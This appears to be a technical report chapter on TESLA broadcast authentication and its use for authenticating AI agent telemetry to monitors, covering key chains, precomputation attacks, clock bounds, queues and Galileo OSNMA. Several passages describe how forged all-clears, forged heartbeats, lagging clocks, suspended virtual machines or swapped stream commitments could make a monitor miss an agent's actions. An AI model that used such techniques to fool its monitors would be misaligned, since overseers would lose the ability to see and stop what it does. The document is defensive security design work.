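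The attacker first builds a table. For each of 2^27 starting values, the attacker applies H 2^13 times, swapping the two halves of the result after each application, and stores only the first and last values. This takes 2^44 applications of F in all. The computation took Kwon and Hong six days on a computer with eight processor cores, and the full table would occupy 2 gigabytes.

The attacker then listens to the broadcasts. Whenever the sender publishes a key, the attacker continues the same process from that key and checks whether it reaches any of the last values in the table. If it does, the attacker works forwards from the corresponding first value, and the value just before the published key is a candidate for the future key.

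The table covers about 2^40 of the 2^64 possible values, so each attempt will probably fail, but the attacker gets about 2^24 attempts in 40 days and can expect roughly one success. Kwon and Hong calculated a 64 per cent chance of at least one success, and eight of their ten simulated runs succeeded. Some candidates are wrong, and the attacker can find out which only by trying them.

The attack was also tested on real sensors, using a one-hour chain already known to produce a correct key. The attacking computer recovered the key in time and sent forged messages in 14 intervals (2.8 seconds). That could be long enough to do lasting damage, because the attacker might replace the sensors' commitments and lock out the real sender.

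The same approach fails against the 16-byte keys in the running example. The sender publishes about 6.9 million keys in 40 days, so an attacker would need a table covering about 2^105 values for a comparable chance of success. Cutting the keys to 8 bytes would save only 1.4 megabytes a day if the sender published each key once, which is too little to justify the risk.

If a deployment has to use short keys, salting protects them against tables built in advance. A salt is an extra input that changes the function, so the sender computes K_i = F(K_{i+1}, s_{i+1}) with a different salt s at each step. If the salt is only the interval number, an attacker can build a table for one number and use it against many chains. Kwon and Hong prefer to combine the number with an already published key from an earlier chain, which nobody could have predicted long in advance. *T/Key* (2017), a password scheme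 based on S/KEY, also uses a salt against precomputation.

### Starting the next chain

Once the sender has used K_N, it needs a new chain. An S/KEY user had to reset the system after perhaps 500 to 1,000 logins or lose access. A telemetry sender has to switch chains without a gap, so it should build Tuesday's chain on Monday and deliver the new commitment well before midnight.

The simplest way to authenticate each new chain's commitment is to sign it. At one signature a day, even the 2,420 bytes of ML-DSA-44 are negligible. To avoid signatures, the sender could instead put the new commitment in an ordinary message and tag it with a key from the old chain. But an attacker who obtained a single unpublished key could then introduce their own chain, and the monitors would follow it from then on. Kwon and Hong had this kind of takeover in mind.

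The sender publishes its keys after a delay, so it publishes the last of Monday's keys early on Tuesday. If a monitor misses Monday's final key, K_N, it can't recover it from Tuesday's keys, which come from a different seed, and so can't check the messages from Monday's final interval. The sender should therefore repeat K_N several times.

A monitor that joins at noon with only K_0 must apply F about 86,400 times to check its first key, which takes around 35 milliseconds by the earlier estimate. The sender can spare a weaker device this work by signing a recently published key for the device to start from.

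### Theft of the seed

Anyone who steals K_N can compute every key in the chain. If the chain runs from midnight to midnight and the theft happens at 09:00, the thief can forge telemetry for the remaining 15 hours, and the forgeries will pass every check. A thief who gets an intermediate key, such as K_100,000, can forge messages only up to interval 100,000.

Kwon and Hong consider this a reason to prefer short chains, since a stolen seed is then useful for less time. With independent hourly chains, the thief would have at most an hour. This works only if the sender picks each new seed shortly before using it. Otherwise, the thief may find several seeds in the same place. Short chains also do little against an intruder who stays on the machine and can steal each new seed as it appears. They are more useful against a single leak, such as a stolen backup.

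### Multi-level chains

Signed commitments work only if every receiver can verify a signature. The first sensor nodes could not do this, so a µTESLA sender had to deliver the commitment to each node individually, using a key shared with that node. Liu and Ning, in *Multi-Level µTESLA*, calculate that this would take at least 94 seconds for 2,000 nodes on a 10-kilobit-per-second radio channel, even if the channel were used perfectly.

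Operators can install a commitment in each node beforehand, but a single chain then has to last as long as the network. That requires either a huge number of keys or long intervals, which delay every check. At two intervals a second, a year of telemetry would need about 63 million keys.

Liu and Ning resolve this conflict with two levels of chains. A high-level chain has long intervals and authenticates only commitments. Each of its intervals has its own low-level chain, whose short intervals authenticate the actual messages. With high-level intervals of one hour, a year needs 8,760 high-level keys, and each low-level chain needs 7,200 keys of its own.

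During high-level interval i, the sender broadcasts a commitment message with four parts:

i, K_{i+2,0}, MAC(K'_i, i ‖ K_{i+2,0}), K_{i−1}

Here K_{i+2,0} is the commitment of the low-level chain for interval i + 2, and ‖ means concatenation. The tag uses the current high-level key, K_i, which is still secret, and the last part of the message publishes the previous high-level key. The commitment message in interval i + 1 publishes K_i, so receivers can check the tag and authenticate the commitment before interval i + 2 begins.

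If the sender picks the low-level seeds at random, a receiver that misses the last keys of one low-level chain can never recover them. Liu and Ning therefore compute the seed of each low-level chain from the high-level key for the following interval:

K_{i,m} = F_01(K_{i+1}),

where m is the number of keys in the low-level chain and F_01 is another one-way function. Any later high-level key now leads back to every earlier key on both levels.

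A receiver may still miss a commitment message, so the sender repeats it. If a receiver loses half of all messages and the sender transmits ten copies, the chance of missing every copy is less than 0.1 per cent. With one-minute intervals on the same radio channel, the copies take up about 0.5 per cent of the bandwidth. A receiver that misses every copy has to store the messages from interval i + 2 until the sender publishes K_{i+3} in interval i + 4. With hourly intervals, the wait is more than an hour, which is too long for live monitoring. An attacker also has good reason to flood receivers with forged commitment messages.

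Liu and Ning extend the design to more than two levels but recommend using as few as possible because each level adds messages to send and store. The top chain still has a fixed end. Kwon and Hong's X-TESLA removes this limit by running two chains side by side. Keys from the upper chain authenticate the next lower chain's commitment. The sender computes the last key of the lower chain from the first key of the next upper chain, so receivers can check the new upper chain against the lower one. Their prototype used 2^8 upper keys and 2^16 lower keys, enough for 3.6 hours at 200-millisecond intervals, and a PC computed the required chains in 0.8 seconds.

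Agent telemetry rarely needs multi-level key chains, because its monitors can verify signatures. Independent chains with signed commitments are simpler, and they limit the damage from a stolen seed to one chain. In a multi-level design, a stolen high-level seed exposes every low-level chain below it.

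## Delayed key disclosure

TESLA adds a timetable for publishing the keys of a key chain. A message has to arrive before its key becomes public, so a monitor also needs the approximate time on the sender's clock.

### Earlier protocols

The main problem for designers was how the sender could know when a key was safe to publish. *Efficient and Secure Source Authentication for Multicast* (Perrig, Canetti and colleagues, 2001) credits Cheung with the first use of delayed disclosure, for messages between network routers. Cheung assumed that all the routers' clocks agreed to within a known error and did not consider receivers with different network delays.

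The Guy Fawkes protocol, which Anderson and colleagues published in 1998, authenticates messages between two parties. Either the receiver acknowledges each message before the sender sends the next, or a timestamping service stamps every message. With a round trip of 400 ms, waiting for acknowledgements would limit the sender in the running example to 2.5 messages a second instead of 20. The protocol also can't tolerate lost messages.

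Bergadano, Cavagnino and Crispo proposed a similar protocol for groups, in which the sender waits for an acknowledgement from every receiver and nobody needs a synchronised clock. Perrig and colleagues found an attack on it. The attacker joins under its own name as one of the sender's receivers and intercepts the traffic between the sender and a victim. The sender publishes the key after receiving a valid acknowledgement from the attacker rather than the victim, and the attacker uses that key to send the victim a different message in the sender's name.

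TESLA relies on clocks instead. Perrig, Canetti and colleagues (2000) introduced it in *Efficient authentication and signing of multicast streams over lossy channels* for uses such as internet radio and satellite broadcasts, which might have millions of receivers. After the initial set-up, a receiver never has to send anything back.

### Setting up the sender and the monitor

The sender builds its key chain and chooses a start time T_0, an interval length T_int and a disclosure delay of d intervals. Interval i begins at T_0 + i × T_int. The sender uses K_i in interval i and publishes it in interval i + d. The sender sends no messages in interval 0 because K_0 is public from the beginning.

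A monitor needs the signed commitment, the schedule and the clock bound D_t, and it should check that they are current. *Analysing a Stream Authentication Protocol Using Model Checking* (Broadfoot and Lowe, 2002) describes a version of TESLA in which the receiver first sends a random number and the sender signs that number together with the commitment. This prevents an attacker from answering a new request with an old reply.

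The sender should not announce a change of schedule in the telemetry itself. Perrig and colleagues warn that a receiver that missed the announcement would keep using the old schedule. If the sender shortens the delay from three intervals to two and one monitor misses the change, that monitor will accept messages for a full interval after their keys have become public, giving an attacker 500 ms to forge them.

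### What the sender transmits

A message M_j sent in interval i has four parts:

M_j, i, MAC(K'_i, M_j), K_{i−d}

The sender computes the tag with K'_i, the MAC key it derives from K_i. The last part of the message discloses an older key. With a delay of two intervals, every message in interval 20 has a tag made with K'_20 and also discloses K_18.

The tag doesn't have to cover the interval number. If an attacker changes the number from 20 to 21, the monitor checks the tag with the wrong key and rejects the message. The published key doesn't need a tag either, because the monitor checks it against the chain.

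TESLA adds a 4-byte interval number, a 16-byte tag and a 16-byte key to each message in the running example. These 36 bytes per message add up to 62 megabytes a day, compared with 111 megabytes for Ed25519 signatures. Each interval contains ten messages, so the sender publishes every key ten times, and a monitor that misses nine of the copies still gets the key. Publishing each key once would reduce the total to about 37 megabytes a day.

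### The monitor's four tests

Perrig and colleagues specify four tests, which the monitor carries out in this order:

1. **Safety.** The monitor records the time T on its own clock when the message arrives. The sender's clock can't be later than T + D_t, so the latest interval the sender can have reached is x = floor((T + D_t − T_0) / T_int), where floor means rounding down to a whole number. The message is safe if x < i + d. The monitor can't check a safe message's tag yet, so it stores the message, its interval number and its tag.
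2. **New key.** The monitor checks whether it already has K_{i−d} or a later key. If it does, the published key is of no further use.
3. **Key verification.** If the key is new, the monitor applies F until it reaches the last key it accepted. If the values differ, it discards the newly arrived message.
4. **Message verification.** The monitor derives K'_{i−d} from the new key and recomputes the tags of the stored messages from interval i − d. It releases the messages whose tags match and discards the others. It does the same for stored messages from any earlier intervals whose keys it had missed.

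For the running example, let T_0 be 0 and suppose that the sender's and monitor's clocks happen to agree. The sender transmits a message at 10.30 s, in interval 20, and the message arrives at 10.47 s. The monitor computes

x = floor((10.47 + 0.05) / 0.5) = 21.

This is less than 20 + 2, so the message is safe. The sender starts publishing K_20 at 11.00 s, and the key reaches the monitor at about 11.2 s. The monitor can then verify the message, about 0.9 seconds after the sender transmitted it.

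If a copy of the message arrives at 10.96 s, x is floor(11.01 / 0.5) = 22, and the monitor refuses it. K_20 is still secret at that moment, but the monitor has to allow for the sender's clock being 50 ms ahead of its own. It can't tell whether a late message is forged or genuine but delayed. The key inside a late message can still be useful, and the 2001 version by Perrig and colleagues has the receiver check that key even if the message is unsafe.

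A copy that arrives at 10.80 s will pass, because x is still 21. An attacker can therefore make the monitor accept the same record twice within a short period. To prevent this, Perrig and colleagues suggest putting a sequence number in the part of the message the tag covers.

### Why an outsider can't forge a message

Suppose a message with interval number i passes the safety test and its tag later turns out to be correct. When the message arrived, the sender could not have reached interval i + d, so it had not yet published K_i. This leaves open whether an outsider could have made the tag before K_i was published.

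The outsider could not have computed K_i from the keys that were already public, since that would have meant inverting F. The outsider also could not have used the genuine tags from interval i to recover the key or compute a tag for a new message, because a secure MAC prevents both. Making the tag with a different key and later sending that key to the monitor as K_i would have failed too, because the monitor accepts only a key that leads back to the commitment, and the outsider can't feasibly find a second one that does. The sender must therefore have made the tag.

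This argument depends on the clock bound D_t, but not on network speed. If messages take longer than expected, the monitor will refuse some genuine ones but won't accept any forgeries. If the sender's clock is further ahead than D_t allows, however, the monitor may consider a message safe after its key has become public.

### Choosing the interval and the delay

A disclosure delay that is too short makes the monitor refuse genuine messages, and one that is too long slows down verification. Perrig and colleagues recommend

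d = ceil(RTT / T_int) + 1,

where RTT is a reasonable upper limit on the round trip and ceil means rounding up. For the running example this gives ceil(400 / 500) + 1 = 2.

The formula uses the round trip because a monitor may obtain D_t by asking the sender for the time, and the resulting bound is too high by the request's travel time. When a telemetry message arrives, T + D_t is therefore later than the time of sending by the travel times of the request and the message, which add up to about one round trip. For a message sent at the very end of interval i, x can be as high as i + ceil(RTT / T_int), so the disclosure delay has to be at least ceil(RTT / T_int) + 1 intervals.

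With d = 1, the sender would publish K_20 as soon as interval 21 began. If messages took 170 ms to arrive and the clock bound were 50 ms, the monitor would reject everything sent in the last 220 ms of each interval, or about 44 per cent of genuine telemetry. With d = 2, even a message sent at the end of an interval has 450 ms to arrive if the clocks agree.

For the interval length, Perrig and colleagues suggest the greater of two values, the usual gap between messages and the longest one-way network delay. The running example has a 50 ms gap and a one-way delay of about 200 ms, so their rule would give 200 ms instead of 500. These are the results for several interval lengths, all with a 400 ms round trip:

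| T_int | d | Time between sending a message and publishing its key | Keys per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 9 | 400–450 ms | 1,728,000 |
| 100 ms | 5 | 400–500 ms | 864,000 |
| 200 ms | 3 | 400–600 ms | 432,000 |
| 500 ms | 2 | 500–1,000 ms | 172,800 |
| 1,000 ms | 2 | 1,000–2,000 ms | 86,400 |

Shorter intervals reduce the delay, but under this rule it never falls below one round trip. Shortening the interval from 500 ms to 200 ms cuts the longest delay by 400 ms, while shortening it further to 50 ms cuts only another 150 ms and requires four times as many keys.

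A single delay also has to suit the slowest monitor. With 100 ms intervals, an operator's monitor with a 20 ms round trip could use d = 2 and verify messages after 100 to 200 ms, while an auditor further away would need d = 5. Perrig and colleagues describe how the sender can support both by attaching two tags to each message, one for each delay. Both tags use keys from the same chain, so the sender still publishes only one key at a time. Each MAC key also depends on the delay it is for, because otherwise an attacker could move a tag from one position to the other and claim the message came from a different interval.

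### Acting before the key arrives

A one-second delay hardly matters if a person will read the alarm ten minutes later, but it could matter if an agent is sending customer files to an outside address. At 50 megabytes a second, the agent can send another 45 megabytes in the 0.9 seconds before the monitor verifies the alarm.

Perrig and colleagues allow a receiver to use messages before verifying them if it can undo the effects. Their example is a video player that shows unverified pictures and, if the check fails, stops and warns the viewer to ignore the last part. A monitor could similarly pause the agent as soon as an alarm arrives and let it continue if the tag turns out to be wrong. A false alarm would then delay the agent by about a second. The monitor should wait for the key before doing anything harder to reverse, such as deleting the agent's working files or waking an engineer.

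An attacker could exploit even this cautious rule by sending a forged alarm every half second, which would keep the agent paused indefinitely even though every alarm would later fail verification. The monitor therefore needs a limit, perhaps three failed alarms an hour, after which it stops acting on alarms it has not yet verified. An attacker who reaches this limit can delay the response to a genuine alarm by only about a second.

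The monitor shouldn't act on an unverified all-clear. Suppose it has paused an agent because of a suspicious file transfer, and a message arrives stating that the user approved the transfer. If the message is forged and the monitor resumes the agent immediately, the transfer may finish before the monitor detects the forgery. Waiting for the key delays the agent by a second, but the monitor can't recall files that have already been sent. The monitor should also reset its missing-heartbeat timer only after verifying a heartbeat, since forged heartbeats can hide the loss of the sender.

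Some alarms will arrive too late to pass the safety test, either by accident or because an attacker delayed them. The monitor can never verify such an alarm from its original tag. If the monitor can contact the sender, it can ask the sender to resend the alarm with a tag for the current interval. For alarms and approvals that need an immediate response, the sender could also attach an Ed25519 signature, which the monitor can check on arrival.

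Perrig and colleagues proposed another way to let receivers verify most messages immediately. The sender, instead of the receiver, holds each message for the length of the disclosure delay and includes its hash in an earlier message. In the running example, message 21 would carry the hash of message 41, which the sender transmits one second later. Message 41 also contains the key for message 21. The monitor uses this key to verify message 21, then uses the hash in message 21 to verify message 41 immediately.

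This reduces the data the monitor has to store, but it is a poor choice for urgent telemetry. An alarm would sit on the sender's machine for a second before anyone else received it, so the monitor couldn't act on it provisionally. If an attacker stopped the sender during that second, the alarm would be lost.

### The last message needs another key

A sender has to stay active after its last message because the monitor still needs the key for that message. If the agent finishes its task at 10.30 s, the sender has to wait until at least 11.00 s and then publish K_20. Perrig and colleagues say it should send an empty message containing the key. It would be sensible to send several in case the network loses one. The sender also needs to do this during each long quiet period, unless it already sends regular heartbeats.

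An abrupt stop is more serious. If an attacker shuts down the sender's machine at 10.60 s, the sender has published K_19 but not K_20 or K_21. The monitor has about a dozen messages from the last 0.6 seconds that it can't verify, and these may be the records of the attack itself. The monitor should keep them, marked as unverified, and treat the missing keys as a reason for alarm. A second program with a copy of the chain could publish the missing keys after a crash, but an intruder could then steal the seed from either program.

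A monitor can compute earlier keys from any later one, so an attacker who wants to stop it from verifying an alarm has to block the alarm's key and every key after it. The monitor would then notice that all telemetry had stopped.

### Security proofs

According to Perrig and colleagues, the original TESLA paper only sketched a security proof. *Proving Correctness of the Basic TESLA Multicast Stream Authentication Protocol with TAME* (Archer, 2002) turned that sketch into a proof that a computer could check. Archer studied the simplest version of the protocol, in which the sender transmits one message per interval and each message contains a commitment to the next key. The proof assumes that the attacker controls the network but can't invert the cryptographic functions.

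Archer proved that every message that passes the receiver's checks came from the sender. The proof is by induction. It assumes that the previous message, which contains the commitment to the current key, is genuine, and shows that the current message must be genuine too. It relies on nineteen supporting results about message order, timing and what the attacker can know.

Archer considered it infeasible to analyse TESLA by model checking, in which a program searches every state that a simplified model of a system can reach. A stream can go on indefinitely with new keys, so the number of states appeared to be infinite. Broadfoot and Lowe responded with a model that reuses each key as if it were new once the sender and receiver no longer need it. The model replaces the old key everywhere in the attacker's memory with a single "background" key that stands for all expired keys. The attacker can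 still do everything that the old keys made possible, but the model needs only a small number of keys.

The search found no attack on TESLA with one sender and one receiver, either with separate keys or with a key chain. Broadfoot and Lowe explain why additional receivers, or additional senders with different identities, would not help an attacker. The result does not extend to a sender that runs several streams at once and signs all their commitments with the same key, because an attacker can then make a receiver confuse one stream with another.

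That exception could easily arise in agent telemetry, because one machine may run many agents. When a monitor requests one agent's stream, the attacker could send the signed commitment for a harmless agent's stream instead, followed by the harmless agent's genuine telemetry. Every tag would be valid, but the monitor would be watching the wrong agent. Signing the stream's name together with its commitment should prevent this, as long as the monitor checks the name.

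The models also omit parts of the protocol. In the key-chain model of Broadfoot and Lowe, a receiver that loses a message must restart with a new signature, so their result doesn't cover a monitor that computes missing keys from a later one. Neither analysis includes the separate function F' for deriving MAC keys. Archer saw no security benefit in it, but a model that treats the chain function and the MAC as unrelated can't reveal forgeries that are possible when a designer uses HMAC for both.

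Both analyses also assume that the receiver has a correct limit on the sender's time. Perrig and colleagues call the timing checks by far the most delicate part of an implementation and advise recording the arrival time as soon as possible. Lomuscio and Woźna later used TESLA as a test case for a logic that describes what each party knows at each time (*A complete and decidable security-specialised logic*).

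### TESLA for 5G phones

No published work seems to use delayed disclosure for AI agent telemetry, although some may have been missed. A recent design for mobile networks gives some idea of the drawbacks and benefits on modern hardware. 5G base stations regularly broadcast information that phones need to connect, but they don't authenticate it. An attacker can broadcast false information at higher power and make nearby phones choose a fake base station.

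*TESLA-for-5G* (Song, Reiter and Kwon, 2026) proposes signing a key-chain commitment for each base station and using TESLA to authenticate the repeated broadcasts. A phone has to read the broadcast again whenever its connection goes from active to idle, even if it has not moved. With TESLA, it verifies one signature when it enters a cell and then usually has to check only a MAC and some steps along the key chain.

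The intervals last 160 ms, the same as the broadcast period. Phones and base stations set their clocks by GPS because an attacker could forge a base station's timing signals. The disclosure delay d is one interval, although the usual advice is to use at least two. This works because the base station broadcasts on a fixed schedule and can avoid sending near the end of an interval. An agent's sender may create a record at any moment, so it can't use d = 1 in the same way unless it holds records back.

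The TESLA data adds 53 bytes to each broadcast. Sixteen of them are the commitment to the next key chain, which lets a phone change chains without verifying another signature. If the new chain has a different schedule, the phone needs a new signed message.

Song and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols, to check the design against an attacker who controls the network and can steal the signing keys of individual base stations. They proved that a phone accepts a broadcast only if a legitimate base station sent it, unless the attacker has stolen that station's signing key. They also proved that phones reject replays from earlier intervals. The model fixes d at 1, lets a phone check only one message per interval, and represents time by the order of events.

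In 50 simulated runs, a phone that already had the commitment took an average of 109 ms (median about 160 ms) to authenticate a broadcast and connect to the cell. A phone new to the cell took 289 ms on average. Song and colleagues calculated a worst case of 320 ms by adding a 160 ms wait for the signed commitment to a 160 ms wait for the key. Actual delays may be slightly longer, since the step after verifying the signature took an average of 171 ms in their tests.

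Hussain and colleagues had rejected TESLA for this purpose because of its delay. Song and colleagues reply that a phone is usually idle after reading the broadcast, so its user won't notice the delay. They cite data from 23,388 phones on an American network, where about 95 per cent of idle periods lasted longer than 320 ms. A monitor can't count on a similar pause, because an agent may continue to act while its telemetry awaits verification.

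To estimate the savings, Song and colleagues recorded the activity of two phones, one in Durham, North Carolina, and one in Seoul, for more than 370 hours each. In simulations based on these records, TESLA reduced daily verification overhead by 55 per cent for the Durham phone and 65 per cent for the Seoul phone, compared with checking a signature every time. These figures use the best combination of optional features for each phone; without those features, the reductions were 34 per cent for Durham and 30 per cent for Seoul.

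The absolute savings are tiny. Estimated computing time fell from 42.1 to 18.9 milliseconds a day in Durham and from 149.6 to 52.6 in Seoul. A phone that rarely reads broadcasts can need more computation with TESLA than with signatures, because it has to apply F many times to catch up with the current key. One optional feature wakes the phone before each key chain ends. When combined only with chain renewal, this feature made TESLA need 21 per cent more computation than signatures on the Durham phone.

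A telemetry monitor should save proportionally more because it receives messages continuously and rarely has to catch up. By the earlier estimates for a 1.6 GHz processor, verifying a day of telemetry in the running example would take about 2.8 seconds of computing time with TESLA and 142 seconds with Ed25519. Even 142 seconds is less than 0.2 per cent of one core's time over a day.

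## Clock bounds and message queues

The clock bound in TESLA's safety test, D_t, limits only how far the sender's clock can be ahead of the monitor's. The monitor doesn't need to limit how far behind the sender's clock can be, because a sender whose clock is behind publishes its keys late by the monitor's clock, so they stay secret for longer.

### Measuring the bound

Perrig and colleagues obtain the bound with one request and one reply:

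1. The monitor reads its own clock, t_r, and sends a request.
2. The sender reads its clock, t_s, when the request arrives, and returns both times.
3. The monitor computes D_t = t_s − t_r + S, where S allows for the clocks drifting apart later.

To see why this is safe, let δ be the sender's true lead and u the time the request takes to travel. When the request leaves, the sender's clock shows t_r + δ. When it arrives, the clock shows t_r + δ + u, so

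t_s − t_r = δ + u.

Since u can't be negative, the result is never smaller than the true lead. If the sender in the running example is 10 ms ahead and the request takes 30 ms, the difference is 40 ms, and adding a drift allowance of 10 ms gives a D_t of 50 ms.

The reply's travel time doesn't affect the bound, because the sender reads its clock before replying. A slow request only makes the bound larger than necessary. The monitor can repeat the exchange and keep the smallest bound, as long as each one includes a large enough allowance for clock drift since it was measured.

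Perrig and colleagues choose S, the allowance for clock drift, to cover the whole session. If the two clocks can drift apart by 50 microseconds a second, a day-long session needs an allowance of 4.3 seconds. That allowance would make a monitor with a two-interval disclosure delay refuse everything. At the same drift rate, a 10 ms allowance lasts 200 seconds, so the monitor should repeat the exchange about every three minutes.

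### Using a time server

Direct synchronisation requires the sender to answer every monitor and sign each reply. Three monitors are no burden, since one processor core can make about 38,000 Ed25519 signatures a second at the speed given earlier. For very large numbers of receivers, Perrig and colleagues let the sender answer many requests with one signature on a hash tree, a structure that combines many values into a single hash. If a million receivers send requests within 50 ms, each reply needs 20 extra hashes, or 200 bytes.

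The sender and the monitor can instead each synchronise with a time server, which suits an agent whose machine accepts no incoming connections. The sender's clock is then ahead of the monitor's by at most the sender's lead over the server plus the monitor's lag behind the server.

Those two limits come from different halves of an exchange with the server. *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers* (Anderson, Lo and Walter, 2024) shows this with inequalities for satellite navigation. The monitor's lag is less than the server's clock reading when the monitor's request arrives minus the monitor's clock reading when it sent the request. The sender's lead is less than the sender's clock reading when a reply arrives minus the server's clock reading when it sent the reply. If these differences are 15 ms and 25 ms, adding 10 ms for drift again gives a bound of 50 ms.

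If the sender and the monitor use different time servers, the servers' clocks may also differ. *Use of TESLA in the ALC and NORM Protocols* (Roca, Francillon and Faurite, 2008) adds a third term to the bound for this difference. The draft describes the sender's term as its lag behind the time server, but the term should be its lead. If the sender is 100 ms ahead of the server, its lag is −100 ms, and using that instead of +100 ms would make the bound 200 ms too small.

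### Authenticating the time

An attacker who could forge the sender's reply could make t_s too early. Subtracting 600 ms from t_s, for example, would lower the monitor's bound by 600 ms. A signature prevents this forgery, but an attacker could also lower the bound by replaying an old signed reply. If the monitor accepted a reply from ten minutes ago, its bound would be ten minutes too low, and it would accept messages forged long after their keys became public.

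The monitor therefore puts a fresh random number in each request, as it does when it asks for the commitment, and the sender signs that number together with t_s. Signing only t_s and t_r is weaker, because t_r is predictable. An attacker could request a signed reply for a future value of t_r, then deliver that reply when the monitor sends its request at that time.

Most servers set their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP), and an extension called Network Time Security authenticates its messages. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) put the usual accuracy of secured NTP at tens of milliseconds over the public internet. But Anderson and colleagues point out that an attacker can still delay authenticated messages. NTP estimates the clock error as if the request and the reply took equally long. If an attacker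 delays the reply by 1.2 seconds, the monitor calculates that its clock is 600 ms fast and sets it back.

A monitor that measures D_t after this correction stays secure, with a bound about 600 ms larger. If it instead relies on NTP to keep it within 50 ms, it will be 600 ms behind, and the error will go undetected. Anderson and colleagues consider it helpful to query several servers and reject slow replies, but this still leaves an uncertainty of up to one round trip.

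### When the monitor's clock is wrong

The earlier message from interval 20 was sent at 10.30 s and received at 10.47 s. If the monitor's clock is 600 ms ahead, it shows 11.07 s on receipt. Adding D_t gives 11.12 s, which is in interval 22, when the sender starts publishing K_20, so the monitor refuses a genuine message. If this continues, most of the telemetry will fail the test, and the operator will probably look for the cause.

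Now let the clock be 600 ms behind. The sender publishes K_20 at 11.00 s. An attacker uses it to tag "no files deleted" as a message from interval 20, and delivers the forgery at 11.05 s. The monitor's clock shows 10.45 s, so

x = floor((10.45 + 0.05) / 0.5) = 21.

This is less than 22, so the monitor stores the forgery as safe and later finds that its tag is correct. Forgeries for interval 20 continue to pass until 11.55 s. Genuine messages also pass more easily than before. Anderson and colleagues write that a lagging clock breaks TESLA's security "without any warning to the receiver."

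A monitor can also check for keys that arrive too early. If its clock is 600 ms behind, K_20 arrives at about 11.2 s but the clock shows 10.6 s. Even after the monitor adds D_t, the sender shouldn't have published that key yet. Only the sender could have released it, so either the sender broke its schedule or the clock bound is wrong. Either way, the monitor should stop accepting telemetry as authentic and measure the bound again. An attacker can defeat this check by delaying the genuine keys as well, so it doesn't replace regular synchronisation.

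### Messages held in a queue

Telemetry software often sends records in batches. By default, OpenTelemetry's libraries typically hold log records for up to 1 second and spans (records of timed operations) for up to 5 seconds. Either delay is long enough to cause problems with a two-interval disclosure delay.

If a collector holds the message from 10.30 s for 5 seconds, it reaches the monitor at 15.47 s. By then the sender could be in interval 31, so the monitor refuses the message. It will also refuse any other message that the collector holds for 5 seconds, even though there has been no attack.

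A sender that batches messages on its machine should choose the interval and compute the tag after batching, when a message leaves the machine. The record still arrives late, but its key is as fresh as it would be without batching. The record can include a timestamp to show when the event happened.

If there is a queue between the sender and the monitor, a small program at the entrance to the monitor's network can stamp each message with its arrival time before the message enters the queue. The monitor later applies the safety test to that stamp instead of its own time of receipt. Perrig and colleagues describe a related use of stored arrival times, in which a receiver collects a stream, synchronises its clock afterwards, and only then tests the messages.

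The monitor has to trust the stamping program as much as itself, since a false stamp can make a forgery look safe. The clock bound must also apply to the stamping program's clock. If the queue isn't trusted, the program should attach a MAC to the message and its stamp, using a key shared only with the monitor. Otherwise an intruder in the queue could insert a forgery with an earlier arrival time. Monitors in three organisations would normally need three stamping programs, because a shared one could give all of them false stamps.

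The other option is to lengthen the disclosure delay. Adding 5 seconds to the 400 ms round trip in the usual formula gives

d = ceil(5,400 / 500) + 1 = 12.

With d = 12, the sender publishes each key up to 6 seconds after using it. The keys may have to wait in the collector too, which could add another 5 seconds before the monitor can verify anything. These are the results for the message sent at 10.30 s, if the collector holds everything for 5 seconds:

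| Where the arrival time is recorded | d | Sender publishes K_20 | K_20 reaches the monitor | Time from sending to verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the queue | 2 | 11.0 s | 16.2 s | Never, because the message is late |
| After the queue | 12 | 16.0 s | 21.2 s | 10.9 s |
| Before the queue | 2 | 11.0 s | 16.2 s | 5.9 s |

Early stamping also tolerates unexpected delays. If the queue backs up for ten minutes, a monitor that relies on d = 12 will refuse everything in it, while the early stamps remain valid. A longer disclosure delay is easier to deploy because it needs no extra trusted program, but it is suitable only if the queue has a reliable maximum delay and nobody needs to act quickly. Alarms should bypass the queue in both cases.

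### Suspended virtual machines

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. Its host can suspend it, for example to save resources while an agent waits for a user, and its clock may stop in the meantime. When it resumes, the clock can be minutes or hours behind until a time service corrects it.

Suspending the monitor is dangerous because its clock can stop too. If the monitor stops at 14:00 and resumes at 14:10 with its clock still at 14:00, ten minutes of keys are already public. An attacker can use them to forge a complete record of those ten minutes, and the messages will pass the safety test. Renewing the clock bound on a three-minute timer won't help, because the timer stops as well.

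*Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers* addresses a similar problem, a navigation receiver that is switched off, by requiring a clock that keeps running. A monitor on a virtual machine could get the time from its host or, more simply, repeat the signed exchange with the sender whenever it resumes. It shouldn't treat any waiting message as safe until that exchange finishes.

When the sender is suspended, its clock falls behind and the monitor refuses its messages. The risk comes from correcting the clock after the monitor has measured the bound D_t. If the sender is ten minutes behind during the measurement and a time service then moves its clock forward ten minutes, the bound becomes ten minutes too low. The sender should therefore correct its clock before it answers any time request. If the clock has to jump forward later, the sender should stop publishing keys until every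 monitor has measured a new bound.

### Galileo's time requirement

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, uses delayed disclosure in Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). This public service lets receivers check that navigation data, such as the satellites' orbits, came from Galileo. According to the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025), each participating satellite transmits 600 bits of authentication data every 30 seconds. Sending one 64-byte signature at that rate would take about 26 seconds.

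*Improving Galileo OSNMA Time To First Authenticated Fix* (2024) gives the gap between the last bit of a tag and the first bit of its key as 30 seconds. The European Union requires a receiver to know Galileo's time to within 15 seconds, half that gap. The receiver compares the time in the satellite signal with its own clock and stops using OSNMA if they differ by 15 seconds or more. A forger has to wait at least 30 seconds for the key, so the time in a forged signal is at least 30 seconds old. Even if the receiver's clock is almost 15 seconds behind, the two times differ by more than 15 seconds, so the receiver rejects the forgery.

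Galileo also sends some tags whose keys it discloses 300 seconds later than usual. A receiver with a poorer clock can use these tags if its uncertainty is below 165 seconds, but with a larger uncertainty it must not use OSNMA. A telemetry sender can choose a longer disclosure delay for a monitor with a poor clock, whereas Galileo's delays are the same for everyone, so each receiver needs a clock accurate enough for them.

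According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*, public testing of OSNMA began on 15 November 2021 and the initial service was declared on 24 July 2025. Inside GNSS (2026) reported that by early 2026 the focus had moved to adoption. The European Union offers no guarantee and restricts the service to uses that don't affect human safety, unless certified or otherwise approved systems complement it.

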